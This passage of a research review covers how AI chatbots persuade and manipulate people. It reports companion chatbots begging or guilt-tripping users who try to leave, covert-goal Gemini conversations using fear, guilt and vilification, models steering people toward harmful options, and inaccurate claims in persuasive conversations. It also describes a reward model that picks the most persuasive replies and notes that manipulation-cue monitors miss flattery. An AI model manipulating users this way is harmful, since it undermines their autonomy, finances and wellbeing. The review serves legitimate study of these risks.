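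Much of the remaining effect may be ordinary politeness. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people had written again after an appeal. In 43%, the person responded politely, and in 75% they repeated that they were leaving. When the chatbot begged one participant not to go, they assured it that it had been "more than enough". Another participant, after the chatbot grabbed them, told it they might be back after eight.

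The "one more thing" reply worked as well after a five-minute chat as after a 15-minute one, so it doesn't need a long relationship. It seems to work less well when people suspect manipulation. According to Harvard VPAL's abstract, suspicion reduced the part of the effect that came through curiosity.

### What the appeals cost a company

In the third experiment, 1,137 people each saw one of the replies and were asked how they would react to a company whose chatbot behaved that way. On a 100-point scale, their intention to stop using the app averaged 46 after a neutral reply, 70 after the chatbot begged and 74 after it grabbed the user. These two replies also made people more inclined to warn others about the app and to think the company deserved to be sued.

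The "one more thing" reply did not significantly worsen any of these measures, and its score for leaving the app was 43. It was also the most effective at delaying people, so a company that tested its replies on short-term engagement and complaints would probably keep it. In Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), De Freitas advised companies that profit from engagement to reconsider such tactics, or at least consider using only some of them.

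People reacted to a short exchange in an imaginary app, so their answers may not reliably predict whether they would really leave. But Chai's earlier results suggest the risk is real, because the replies that lengthened its conversations most were not the ones that brought the most people back.

### Who or what wrote the hooks?

De Freitas and colleagues say they don't know whether the emotional appeals came from training, developers' instructions or something else. Their results also count against a simple link between training for engagement and manipulation. Chai is known to have selected replies for engagement, yet its app had the lowest rate of manipulative replies among the five apps that used them. But Chai's system may have changed since 2023, and the other companies may have optimized harder for engagement without publishing anything about it.

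The characters themselves are another possible source of such replies. The researchers picked popular characters on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, and users write many of the characters on such apps. A jealous vampire who refuses to let someone leave may be following a user's script. That would make the reply less deliberate on the company's part, although the company still benefits if people stay.

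Some emotional hooks are clearly designed. Neuroscience News describes a message that Character.ai shows people who try to delete their accounts, warning that they will lose "the love we shared". A notice like this is part of the app's interface, so no model had to learn it. Flourish's clean record shows that a companion app can let users leave, but this may come from training, instructions or both.

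### Do companions make people lonelier?

The effects on people over months matter more than a minute's delay. De Freitas and colleagues found in earlier work that talking to a companion chatbot can relieve loneliness, and people often say the same in interviews. The evidence on longer use is mixed, and most of it can't separate the effects of chatbots from the reasons people turn to them.

The best-designed study so far is a 2025 trial by OpenAI and MIT that randomly assigned people to different ways of using a chatbot over several weeks. The review *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* reports that heavy or emotionally expressive use in the trial was linked to more loneliness and emotional reliance in some cases, while other patterns suggested short-term relief. Random assignment can show the effects of a type of chatbot or conversation, but not of heavy use, because participants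 chose how much to chat and lonely people may have chatted more.

*Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026) surveyed 1,131 American users of Character.AI. Only 12% named companionship as their main reason for using it, but 51% described their chatbot in terms such as "friend" or "partner". Among the 237 people who shared their chats, 93% had at least one conversation involving companionship.

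People who mainly wanted companionship reported lower well-being, by roughly half a standard deviation. The gap was larger among those who used the chatbot intensively or told it more about themselves. For users in general, though, more intensive use went with higher well-being. People with fewer friends and relatives to rely on were more likely to seek companionship from a chatbot and to confide in it.

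The survey therefore doesn't show whether confiding in a companion harms people or unhappy people confide more. Stanford HAI's headline, *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), suggests the first explanation, which the data alone don't justify.

*Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a 12-month study of adults in four English-speaking countries. Lonely people were more likely to turn to chatbots for companionship, and those who did tended to become lonelier later. This order makes it more plausible that chatbot use increased loneliness, but something else, such as a divorce, could have caused both.

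### Is it addiction?

*Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a review of research on problematic AI use, notes that doctors have no official diagnosis of addiction to social chatbots. Many studies instead adapt questionnaires about gaming or social media. Critics object that few of these studies show harm to people's work, health or relationships, and that heavy use without such harm may be only a hobby.

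Estimates of how common dependence is are therefore hard to interpret without knowing how it was defined. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* cites a study in which 76% of 1,000 users showed "light to moderate dependence". With so many users in that range, the questionnaire may be measuring little more than regular use.

The research as a whole is also thin. *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* (Yan, 2026) graded 22 studies on reliance, attachment and related problems, rating the evidence as weaker in sixteen and moderate in six. One reviewer did all the grading, so another might have graded a few studies differently, but research has not shown that attachment causes lasting harm or that addiction is a distinct disorder.

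Better data are hard to get because conversations with chatbots are private. *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship* (Lindahl, 2026) describes a Carnegie Mellon team that is working from court documents and also plans to simulate users. Court cases can show how a relationship with a chatbot went wrong, but not how often that happens.

The clearest sign that people become attached is how they react when a companion changes. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports a study by De Freitas and colleagues of 54,861 Reddit posts from before and after two updates. When Replika removed erotic roleplay in February 2023, the share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38%. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, the share on the ChatGPT forum rose from 20% to 33%. Some people wrote that their chatbot was gone or had become someone else.

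The updates very likely caused much of the distress, because the posts changed so soon after them. However, people who post about chatbots on Reddit are probably more attached to them than most users are, and angry posts are not a clinical assessment. The reaction also leaves developers with a problem, because GPT-5 was reportedly less sycophantic than the model it replaced but also colder, and some of the upset users missed the warmth.

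## Does provoking an emotion change beliefs and actions?

A chatbot can make someone anxious without changing their mind, and a person who changes their mind may still not act differently. Research on health and safety warnings suggests that fear helps persuade people, though the warnings frighten people far more than they persuade them. Experiments with chatbots have mostly tested political arguments, where asking a model for facts has often persuaded people more than asking it for stories. But none of the main experiments tested a model that was told simply to make people afraid or angry, so they provide only indirect evidence about emotional persuasion.

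### Fear appeals

A fear appeal is a message that stresses a danger to get people to follow a recommendation, such as quitting smoking. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples totalling 27,372 people. Fear appeals moved people toward the recommendation by d = 0.29, averaged over attitudes, intentions and behaviour.

Only 71 of the samples were asked how afraid they felt. In those, fear rose by d = 1.00. A random person who received a fear appeal would be more afraid than a random person in the comparison group about 76% of the time, but more persuaded only about 58% of the time. *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior* (Carey, McDermott and Sarma, 2013) also reports a large effect on fear across studies of road safety messages. The correlation between seeing such a message and feeling afraid was 0.64, which corresponds to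 a d of about 1.7 if the groups were equal in size.

Fear may not account for all of the 0.29 effect, because a fear appeal also gives people information. One message in the meta-analysis told women that one in fourteen of them would develop breast cancer. A reader might book a screening because the risk is higher than she had thought, whether or not she feels afraid. Tannenbaum and colleagues point out that researchers rarely measured fear, and that those who did usually only checked that the message was frightening. They seldom tested whether the fear was what persuaded people.

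Highly frightening messages did not persuade people more than moderately frightening ones. Across 21 samples, the difference in persuasion was −0.05, with a plausible range from −0.34 to 0.24. The range is wide, but the result suggests that a system optimized for maximum fear could keep scaring people more without persuading them more.

### When warnings fail

Fear appeals work better when they include an efficacy statement, which assures people that the recommended action works or that they can take it. Appeals with such a statement had an effect of 0.43, compared with 0.21 for those without one. The effect was also 0.43 for one-time actions, such as getting vaccinated, and 0.21 for actions people must repeat, such as exercising.

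A warning can also describe a severe danger without convincing people that they are personally at risk. Messages that stressed only severity improved attitudes and intentions but may not have changed behaviour. Messages that stressed both severity and personal risk improved all three.

Some combinations had no detectable effect. For example, some messages mentioned death and asked people to give up something that supported their self-esteem, such as a warning about fatal crashes aimed at people who are proud of their driving. These had an average effect of −0.11, and the plausible range included zero. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals reliably backfire.

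*Threatening communication*, a stricter meta-analysis with less encouraging results, included only experiments that varied the threat and the efficacy message independently and then measured what people did. Threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high (d = 0.31). This is a better test of whether people need an efficacy message, because it compares groups within the same experiment, but only six studies qualified. The larger meta-analysis had to compare different experiments, which may also have differed in topic or audience, and its outcomes included attitudes and intentions, which are easier to change than behaviour.

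Fear appeals in vaccination campaigns also affect attitudes more than behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions, with stronger effects on attitudes. Only one of the studies measured behaviour, and it found no difference in vaccine uptake between a tetanus flipchart with a fear appeal and one without.

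### Facts and stories in political conversations

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested how chatbots persuade people about politics. About 42,000 adults in the UK took part in their three experiments, some more than once, giving a total participant count of 76,977.

Each participant rated their agreement with one of 707 political statements on a scale from 0 to 100. They then talked for an average of nine minutes with one of 19 models, which tried to win their support for the statement, and rated it again. The researchers randomly gave the model one of eight instructions and compared opinions afterward with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

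The table compares each instruction with the basic one, averaged over all experiments. The last column gives the average number of checkable factual claims per conversation in the third experiment.

| Strategy | Instruction to the model | Effect compared with basic (points) | Claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Give facts and evidence | +2.29 | 21.8 |
| Mixture | Choose among the other strategies | +1.37 | 12.4 |
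| Debate | Argue like a professional advocate | +1.26 | 12.8 |
| Social norms | Show that other people agree | +0.04 | 12.0 |
| Basic | Be as persuasive as possible | 0 | 4.3 |
| Storytelling | Tell stories with emotional details | −0.02 | 6.9 |
| Moral reframing | Appeal to the user's moral values | −0.78 | 2.1 |
| Deep canvassing | Listen and validate feelings, then argue | −1.53 | 2.4 |

The instruction to tell stories persuaded people about as well as the basic instruction, which moved opinions by 8.3 points relative to the control group. Its results ranged from 0.75 points better than the basic instruction in one set of conversations to 0.80 points worse in another.

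Hackenburg and colleagues think that information persuades people because it adds more claims to the conversation. Across the strategies, each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. The exception was the instruction to use social norms, which in the third experiment produced nearly three times as many claims as the basic instruction but persuaded people 0.91 points less. Perhaps a fact about what other people think is a weaker reason to support a policy than a fact about what the policy would do.

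The information instruction also asked the model for facts and told it to build a logical case "rather than using emotional appeals", so the gain could come from adding facts, removing emotion or both. An instruction to present the same facts emotionally would have separated the two effects.

Stories may also work less well when a machine tells them. The storytelling instruction was to describe someone the model had recently spoken to online. Participants had been warned in the consent form that they might be talking to an AI, so some may have doubted that this person existed. Readers felt less empathy for ChatGPT's stories when they knew ChatGPT had written them, and something similar could have happened here. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that the psychological strategies might work better for human persuaders.

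Fear appeals usually concern a danger to the reader and a way to avoid it, but the experiments covered topics such as high-speed rail and corporation tax, which may give people little to fear. The researchers asked participants whether they had enjoyed the conversation and felt understood, but didn't use fear, anger or hope as an outcome. The experiments are good evidence that a chatbot arguing about British policy is more persuasive when asked for facts than when asked for stories, but much weaker evidence about what would happen if it succeeded in frightening someone.

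### Training a chatbot on changed minds

A prompt relies on someone's theory of what persuades people. Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a reward model that could learn this from the results of earlier conversations:

1. **Collect examples.** They took 56,283 conversations from the first experiment, along with how much each participant's opinion had changed.
2. **Cut them up.** They turned each conversation into several partial ones, ending after the first turn, the second turn and so on.
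3. **Train the reward model.** A version of GPT-4o learned to predict the final persuasive effect from each partial conversation. It also had to predict other things, such as the user's next message, which helped keep it from memorizing the examples.
4. **Choose replies.** In new conversations, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies to each message, and the reward model picked the one it expected to persuade the user most.

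The last step is best-of-*k* selection, scored by predicted persuasion instead of predicted emotion. The reward model learned from real changes of opinion, which are much closer to the intended outcome than clicks or thumbs-up ratings.

Selection raised the persuasiveness of two open models from Meta by an average of 2.32 points, from a baseline of 7.3. The smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, rose from 5.9 to 9.0 points, slightly above the 8.5 points for an unmodified GPT-4o in the same experiment. Someone with a small, freely available model could therefore match a commercial model that had recently been among the leading ones. Training the open models to imitate 9,270 especially persuasive conversations did not produce a clear gain.

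The reward model helped the commercial models much less, adding an average of 0.63 points. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models wrote more consistent replies, so the reward model had less variation to choose from.

The reward model tended to select replies with more facts, which added about 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, those extra claims would account for only about 0.35 of the 2.32 points. This estimate is rough because the 0.30 comes from comparing prompts, but it suggests that other causes could explain most of the 2.32 points. The reward model may have picked replies with better facts, clearer explanations or more emotional force. Comparing the emotional tone of the chosen and rejected replies would help to distinguish these explanations.

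### More claims, more errors

Many of the factual claims in these conversations were wrong, even though a conversation full of such claims may look like rational persuasion. GPT-4o with web search rated each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. The researchers counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50, and 81% of all claims did.

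The most persuasive settings tended to produce less accurate claims. When the researchers asked a March 2025 version of GPT-4o for information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. Using the reward model on the open models lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points.

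Hackenburg and colleagues lean toward the view that the models made more mistakes as they made more claims, rather than that the false claims themselves persuaded people. When they told one model to invent evidence whenever a lie would be more persuasive than the truth, it became no more persuasive. But this was a weak test of whether lying works, because the instruction raised the model's share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 points. Their comparison of all the experimental conditions is better evidence. Conditions with more false claims were no more persuasive once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims.

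The cause makes little difference to the person in the conversation. In the conditions that the researchers' analysis identified as most persuasive, opinions moved by an average of 15.9 points, and 30% of the claims were inaccurate. Someone who checked a chatbot for manipulation only by looking for emotional language would miss much of this problem.

### The information prompt on newer models

Asking for facts doesn't make every model more persuasive. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) gave newer models the same information prompt and compared it with a plain request to persuade. Their two experiments, in August and November 2025, had 19,145 participants in total. The topics were a $15 US federal minimum wage and lower college tuition for immigrants without legal status.

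The table shows how many percentage points each model added to the share of people who agreed with its side, compared with a group that had no persuasive conversation. Both experiments included Grok 4.

| Model | Plain prompt | Information prompt |
|---|---|---|
| **August** | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.5 | 19.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.4 | 18.2 |
| Grok 4 | 14.8 | 15.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17.1 | 12.7 |
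| **November** | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |

GPT-5 with the plain prompt had the largest effect of any combination, while GPT-5 with the information prompt had one of the smallest. Chen and colleagues conclude that the information prompt helps Claude and Grok but hurts GPT. The evidence that it hurts GPT is stronger, because the drop was large and appeared in both experiments. In August, Claude and Grok each gained less than 1 point, which could easily be chance because the margin of error on each comparison was about 3 points. Their gains in November were larger but less precisely measured.

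Two issues are also far fewer than 707. Most Americans have probably heard arguments about the minimum wage many times, so a chatbot may have few new facts to offer them. Information could have more effect on opinions about a less familiar policy. The models differ too, but the same prompt made GPT-4.5 more persuasive in the earlier British experiments, so the explanation can't simply be that OpenAI's models argue badly with facts.

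Chen and colleagues also compared chatbots with a real campaign advertisement. On immigration, the ad raised support by 13.5 percentage points and the chatbots by an average of 20.3. An ad lasts a minute at most, while the typical chatbot wrote more than 600 words over seven turns, so some of the difference may come from people spending longer with the argument.

### What did the persuasive chatbots do?

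Chen and colleagues then looked for strategies in the conversations instead of starting from a list. GPT-5 mini read small batches, compared models and prompts, and suggested why some had worked better. The researchers merged its suggestions into ten strategies. GPT-5.2 then rated 4,790 conversations from 1 to 5 on each strategy, and a research assistant checked 100 of them.

Calls to action outside the chat, such as suggestions to sign a petition or phone a representative, had the strongest link with persuasion. Each extra point on the rating for calls to action was associated with 0.38 points more change on a five-point opinion scale. Citing sources and numbers had almost no link with persuasion (0.007). Arguing against the user (−0.33) and admitting uncertainty or trade-offs (−0.12) were associated with less persuasion.

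Chen and colleagues warn that these links are not causal, so they don't show that chatbots should stop rebutting people and tell them to sign petitions. People's reactions may instead shape what the chatbot says. A chatbot will naturally suggest a petition to someone who has started to agree, and it has more to rebut when someone keeps objecting. GPT-5 did use far more calls to action with the plain prompt, which might help explain its success, but only an experiment that randomly adds them could settle this.

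The ten strategies do not include provoking fear, hope or anger. The closest are validating the user's concerns or feelings and appealing to moral values. With the plain prompt, models used more moral appeals and fewer sources than with the information prompt, and were about as persuasive overall. This result is more favourable to moral appeals than the British one, where asking for moral reframing made chatbots less persuasive. But the two tests are not directly comparable, because a model that brings up fairness when it suits the argument may do better than one told to build the whole conversation around it.

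In a third study, published in *Nature* in 2025, Hause Lin and colleagues found evidence that facts make models more persuasive. They tested 12 models in three elections and examined 27 strategies. In one test, they stopped a model from using facts and evidence and measured how persuasive it remained. Chen and colleagues object that this restriction may make a model worse at arguing in general, which would exaggerate the importance of facts. The objection doesn't apply to the British experiments, in which researchers asked models for more facts instead of banning them.

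### Does it help to know the person?

Personalization could make persuasion more effective if different people respond to different arguments. Hackenburg and colleagues tried putting personal information in the chatbot's prompt, using it in training and giving it to the reward model. Depending on the experiment, this information included the person's age, education, political party, trust in AI and explanation of their own opinion.

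On average, personalization added 0.43 points to an effect of about 8.5, and no version of it added more than one point. The gain is probably real but less than a fifth of the gain from asking for information. Hackenburg and colleagues note that some earlier studies, including those led by Salvi, Matz and Simchon, stressed the power of personalized persuasion, while others found little or no benefit. Their sample was much larger than those in past work, so their estimate is more precise, at least for political opinions.

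Chatbots given no personal information in advance could still adapt during the conversation. If someone wrote that they were worried about rent, the model could address that worry directly. The experiments therefore measured how much a profile adds to an already responsive conversation, not how a tailored argument compares with a generic leaflet.

The profiles also contained nothing about emotional weaknesses. They might show that someone was 45 and voted Labour, but not that they lay awake worrying about a sick parent. ChatGPT's custom-written stories drew much more empathy than its stock ones, so tailoring may affect feelings more than political opinions. A companion app that has talked to someone for a year may have far more information about what upsets them than any of these chatbots had.

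### From opinions to actions

A month after the first British experiment, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect on opinions remained. Talking to the chatbot had initially shifted opinions by 8.8 points, compared with 6.1 points for reading a short message it had written. After a month, the effects were almost equal, at 3.2 and 3.0 points.

Feelings may fade faster, as anger at hostile posts on X seemed to do. But a brief feeling can still cause harm, because someone who is frightened or angry for ten minutes can send money or share a false story in that time.

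Emotion may also help by getting people's attention before any persuasion begins. Participants in these experiments were paid, so the chatbot didn't have to attract their attention. Outside a survey, few people may want to spend nine minutes discussing housing policy with a chatbot. Anger gets people to reply to posts, and a promise of "one more thing" keeps them talking to companion apps. An emotional opening followed by a factual argument might therefore work better in ordinary life than either one alone, even if emotion doesn't make the argument more persuasive once people are listening.

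Neither Hackenburg and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues measured whether people later voted, donated or signed anything. The experiments on charity appeals measured donations, but they leave the role of emotion unclear.

To test whether fear itself makes people more or less likely to get vaccinated, researchers could randomly assign them to one of four conversations. One would present facts about the vaccine calmly, and another would present the same facts in a frightening way. A third would be frightening but contain no facts about the vaccine, and the fourth would be about an unrelated topic. Right after the conversation, the researchers would ask people how afraid they felt, and a few weeks later they would check who had been vaccinated. They would also need to repeat the two frightening conversations with clear instructions for getting the vaccine, because fear appeals seem to depend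 on people knowing what to do.

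## Could a capable assistant manipulate people through their emotions?

Two sets of randomized experiments show that an assistant with a hidden goal can lead people to choices they would not otherwise make. The evidence that it does so through emotion is much weaker. In the larger set, appeals to fear and guilt were associated with smaller changes of mind. In the smaller one, chatbots equipped with psychological tactics did no more harm than chatbots that were only given something to sell.

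### Nine experiments with Gemini 3 Pro

Akbulut and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people. They ran nine experiments, one for each combination of three topics (public policy, investing and food supplements) and three countries (the UK, the US and India).

Participants first gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, such as how strongly they supported a policy or how they would split a sum between a safe fund and a risky one. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three groups:

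- One group talked to a version of Gemini that had a covert goal, such as winning support for the policy, and instructions to use particular manipulative tactics.
- Another group talked to a version that had a covert goal but no instructions to manipulate. Its prompt told it not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone.
- The remaining group read cards with one-sided arguments and talked to nobody.

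Conversations lasted at least five exchanges. Participants then gave their opinion again and had two chances to act on it. The first was free, such as signing a petition or asking to speak to an adviser, and the second cost money. In the policy experiments, people could give some or all of a bonus ($3 in the US) to a campaign group that shared their view. In the investing experiments, Americans received an extra dollar that they could keep or put into the portfolio they had just chosen, where it might double or halve. In the supplement experiments, people could trade part of their bonus for a few days' trial.

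Participants learned only at the end that the campaign groups, funds and supplements were fictitious. Their choices are therefore better evidence of behaviour than stated intentions would be, although few people think very hard about a decision involving only a dollar.

### What people believed and did

The table shows the share of each group who did each thing. The switching figures include only people who initially opposed the position Gemini or the cards argued for.

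| Outcome | Told to manipulate | Covert goal only | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: switched sides | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Policy: agreed to sign a petition | 40% | 39% | 34% |
| Policy: donated | 15% | 15% | 12% |
| Investing: switched funds | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Investing: invested the bonus | 62% | 60% | 52% |
| Supplements: switched preference | 55% | 41% | 46% |
| Supplements: paid for a trial | 11% | 10% | 10% |

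Gemini had its largest effects on investing, where it changed both opinions and what people did with their money. On policy, it changed opinions and petition signing, but the small rise in donations could be due to chance. On supplements, people who talked to Gemini were not significantly more likely to pay for a trial than people who read the cards.

The cards are an imperfect comparison because a conversation holds people's attention longer and lets them ask questions. No group talked to an assistant that was just trying to help, so the gap between Gemini and the cards shows how much more effect a one-sided conversation had than one-sided reading. Some of that difference may be ordinary persuasion.

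Comparing the two Gemini groups is a better test of manipulation. On policy, the instruction to manipulate had no significant effect on any outcome. On supplements, it raised the share of people who switched by 14 percentage points. On investing, it had no significant effect on switching, but it raised the share who became much surer of their original choice from 42% to 49%.

Oddly, among people who already leaned toward the supplement Gemini was promoting, the version without manipulation instructions strengthened that preference less often than the cards did (50% compared with 58%). Akbulut and colleagues suspect that safety training on health topics made Gemini stick closely to its script. Participants rated its helpfulness at 2.71 out of 5 on supplements, compared with 4.25 on policy. The cards may also have been unusually convincing because they looked like reviews from other users.

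Results also differed by country, mostly between India and the other two. On policy and supplements, Indian participants were more likely to commit themselves or pay, even though fewer of them became more confident in their opinions. A test that measured only opinions would have missed this difference in behavior.

### Did fear and guilt do the work?

*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), a summary of the research, gives the example of a model that uses fear to push someone into a bad health decision. To measure how often Gemini tried such tactics, Akbulut and colleagues had a language model check every reply in the policy experiments for eight manipulative cues. These included appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, false urgency, and "othering and maligning", which means blaming or vilifying another group. An appeal to fear counted only if it exaggerated a danger or made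 one up.

When Gemini was instructed to manipulate, 30.3% of its replies contained at least one manipulative cue, compared with 8.8% when it had only a covert goal. Appeals to fear, vilification and appeals to guilt were the most common cues in both groups. The researchers also simulated conversations in which Gemini's only task was to help a user decide, and the rate was 1.9%. A covert goal therefore made manipulative cues more common, even without instructions to manipulate.

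These rates are approximate. The checking model was right about 95% of the time on clear examples but only 57% of the time on difficult ones. On the difficult examples, experts barely agreed with the model and agreed even less with ordinary people. The gap between 30.3% and 8.8% is more reliable than either figure because the same model judged both groups.

Propensity was more than three times as high in one group as in the other, yet efficacy on policy was almost the same. Perhaps the arguments persuaded people in both groups and the tactics added nothing, or some tactics may have helped while others backfired, cancelling each other out. Akbulut and colleagues counted cues only in the policy experiments, so we can't tell whether heavier manipulation explains the 14-point difference on supplements.

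They also looked at which tactics were associated with changes of mind. People whose conversations contained appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to move toward Gemini's position or act on it. People were more likely to change their beliefs when Gemini had vilified a group or cast doubt on sources around them, such as the news media. The researchers published these corrected results after finding a data-filtering error in the original.

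### Why the correlation may mislead

Gemini may have turned to fear when people were already resisting, so the pattern doesn't necessarily mean that scaring people is a poor way to persuade them. People's reactions may also have shaped the tactics in Chen and colleagues' study of political chatbots. The invented figures below show how this could produce the same pattern even if fear had no effect. Open-minded people change their minds 60% of the time and stubborn people 20% of the time, whatever the chatbot does, but the chatbot tries fear mostly on the stubborn people.

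| People | Heard a fear appeal | Of those, changed their minds | Heard none | Of those, changed their minds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 open-minded | 20 | 12 | 80 | 48 |
| 100 stubborn | 60 | 12 | 40 | 8 |
| Everyone | 80 | 24 (30%) | 120 | 56 (47%) |

Fear appears to lower persuasion by 17 percentage points. With slightly different numbers, fear could increase persuasion and still appear to reduce it. The positive correlations have the same problem, since it may be easier for a chatbot to vilify politicians when talking to someone who has just complained about them.

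Akbulut and colleagues present these correlations as exploratory and did not correct for testing many of them, so some may be flukes. They also counted attempts to frighten people but did not ask whether anyone felt afraid. Researchers would learn much more from an experiment in which they told Gemini to use fear in some randomly chosen conversations, forbade it in the others, and asked people how afraid they felt.

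### A hidden goal may be enough

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used a better control group but far fewer people. Its 233 participants considered made-up dilemmas about money, such as which product to buy, or about feelings, such as how to handle a conflict. Each dilemma had one good option and three harmful ones. In the emotional dilemmas, the harmful options included blaming oneself and withdrawing from the problem.

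People rated the options, discussed them with one of three chatbots, and rated them again. The first chatbot tried to benefit the user. The second had a hidden goal of promoting a harmful option. The third had the same kind of goal and a list of manipulation strategies from psychology. The table shows how often people switched to a harmful option.

| Chatbot | Money | Feelings |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 28.3% | 12.8% |
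| Hidden goal | 61.4% | 42.3% |
| Hidden goal and strategies | 59.6% | 41.5% |

The paper's abstract gives the first two money figures as 35.8% and 62.3%, a somewhat smaller but still large effect. The strategies did not detectably change how often people switched. This agrees with Akbulut and colleagues' policy results, and it means that someone who wants a manipulative chatbot may need to do little more than give it a goal.

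The chatbot with the strategies appealed to pleasant feelings more often than unpleasant ones. In the emotional dilemmas, 45.8% of its replies used "pleasure induction", which tries to make the person feel good, and only 5.1% used a guilt trip. A monitor that checks for fear and guilt would miss most of this manipulation. Flattery and comfort are also much harder to distinguish from ordinary politeness.

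Few people seemed to realize they were being manipulated. Between 76% and 87% of those who talked to a manipulative chatbot considered it helpful. In the money dilemmas, 28.9% of those who talked to the chatbot with strategies mentioned signs of a hidden motive, compared with 13.2% of those who talked to the one with only a goal and none of those who talked to the helpful one. In the emotional dilemmas, suspicion was too rare for the groups to differ significantly.

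Nobody lost money in this experiment, and people may take advice more readily when nothing is at stake. On the other hand, Sabour and colleagues excluded people whose physical or mental health might have made the study distressing, and those people could be easier to manipulate.

### What simulated users can show

Experiments on people are slow and cannot ethically do serious harm, so many researchers have a language model play the victim. In *CogManip*, Yue, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models this way in 1,000 scenarios. Each model received an objective and talked for four turns with GPT-4o, which played a user who had specified weaknesses and couldn't see the objective. GPT-4o also scored each conversation from 0 to 10 on each of 15 manipulation strategies, based on the tested model's replies and written reasoning.

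The four models that averaged more than 30 points out of a possible 150 were DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3.6-Plus, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.6. All four also ranked near the top of a public leaderboard of general ability. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 ranked second on that leaderboard among the models tested but was not one of the four, so capable models are not necessarily manipulative.

The most common strategies were a form of sycophancy, concealing aims, and pretending to be less able or less certain. Emotional blackmail averaged less than 1 point, but it was the strategy most strongly linked to simulated users giving in, with a correlation of −0.81 with their resistance. Encouraging dependence was second, at −0.73.

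That is the reverse of what Akbulut and colleagues saw in real people, whose opinions moved less when Gemini used fear or guilt. The two studies defined their tactics differently, so they don't directly contradict each other. A language model told to play an insecure person may give in to blackmail because the script seems to call for it, whereas a real person can get annoyed. The correlation is also based on 65 averages, one for each model in each type of scenario, so it could reflect other differences between models or scenarios.

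Simulated users can also change how the tested model behaves. Akbulut and colleagues found manipulative cues in 64.5% of Gemini's replies to simulated users when it was told to manipulate them, more than twice the rate with real people. When Gemini had only a covert goal, the rates were 22.3% with simulated users and 8.8% with real people.

Benchmarks of this kind are still useful for comparing models under the same conditions or checking whether an update has made a model worse. They measure propensity reasonably well, but their efficacy scores only show how well a model can fool GPT-4o.

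### Will models agree to do it?

Someone who wants to use a model to manipulate others also needs one that will comply. FAR.AI, a safety research organization, tests whether models will do so by asking them to persuade a user of claims ranging from harmless opinions to support for terrorism. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on three newer models.

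OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 almost never tried to persuade anyone of clearly harmful claims. Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request, including ones about mass murder and human trafficking. The older Gemini 2.5 Pro complied with 35% of them. When the researchers removed two sentences from the prompt, one describing the exercise as research and one urging the model to try its hardest, Gemini 3 Pro still complied 75% of the time.

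Gemini's compliance also depended on how much it reasoned before answering. It attempted about 90% of the harmful requests on the low setting and about 25% on the high one. GPT and Claude stayed near zero on both settings, so more reasoning is not a general remedy. Their results show that developers can train this behaviour almost entirely out of a capable model. Both models were less strict about conspiracy theories and arguments against human control of AI, refusing only 15% to 20% of those requests.

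This test measures only whether a model tries to persuade people, because researchers cannot ethically test whether real people would come to support terrorism. It also covers only open requests for harm, and someone can ask a model to sell a dubious investment or keep a lonely user talking without mentioning anything extreme.

### Google's threshold for dangerous manipulation

Google has set a formal threshold at which it would treat a model's manipulative ability as dangerous. It calls such thresholds Critical Capability Levels, meaning levels of ability that could raise the risk of severe harm if nobody added safeguards. Google DeepMind (2025) introduced one for manipulation in September 2025. According to Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches it if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and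 the change is likely to cause additional severe harm compared with a world without generative AI.

The definition doesn't say how large a change is "substantial", and Google still describes the threshold as exploratory. The company also sets a lower alert threshold, meant to give a warning before a model reaches the main one. A model that crosses the alert threshold gets a closer assessment and a response plan.

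Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes an experiment with 610 people in the UK. Gemini 3 Pro changed beliefs and behaviour more than cards did on most measures, and it used manipulative cues more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google found no significant difference in efficacy between the two models and concluded that Gemini 3 Pro was not close to the alert threshold.

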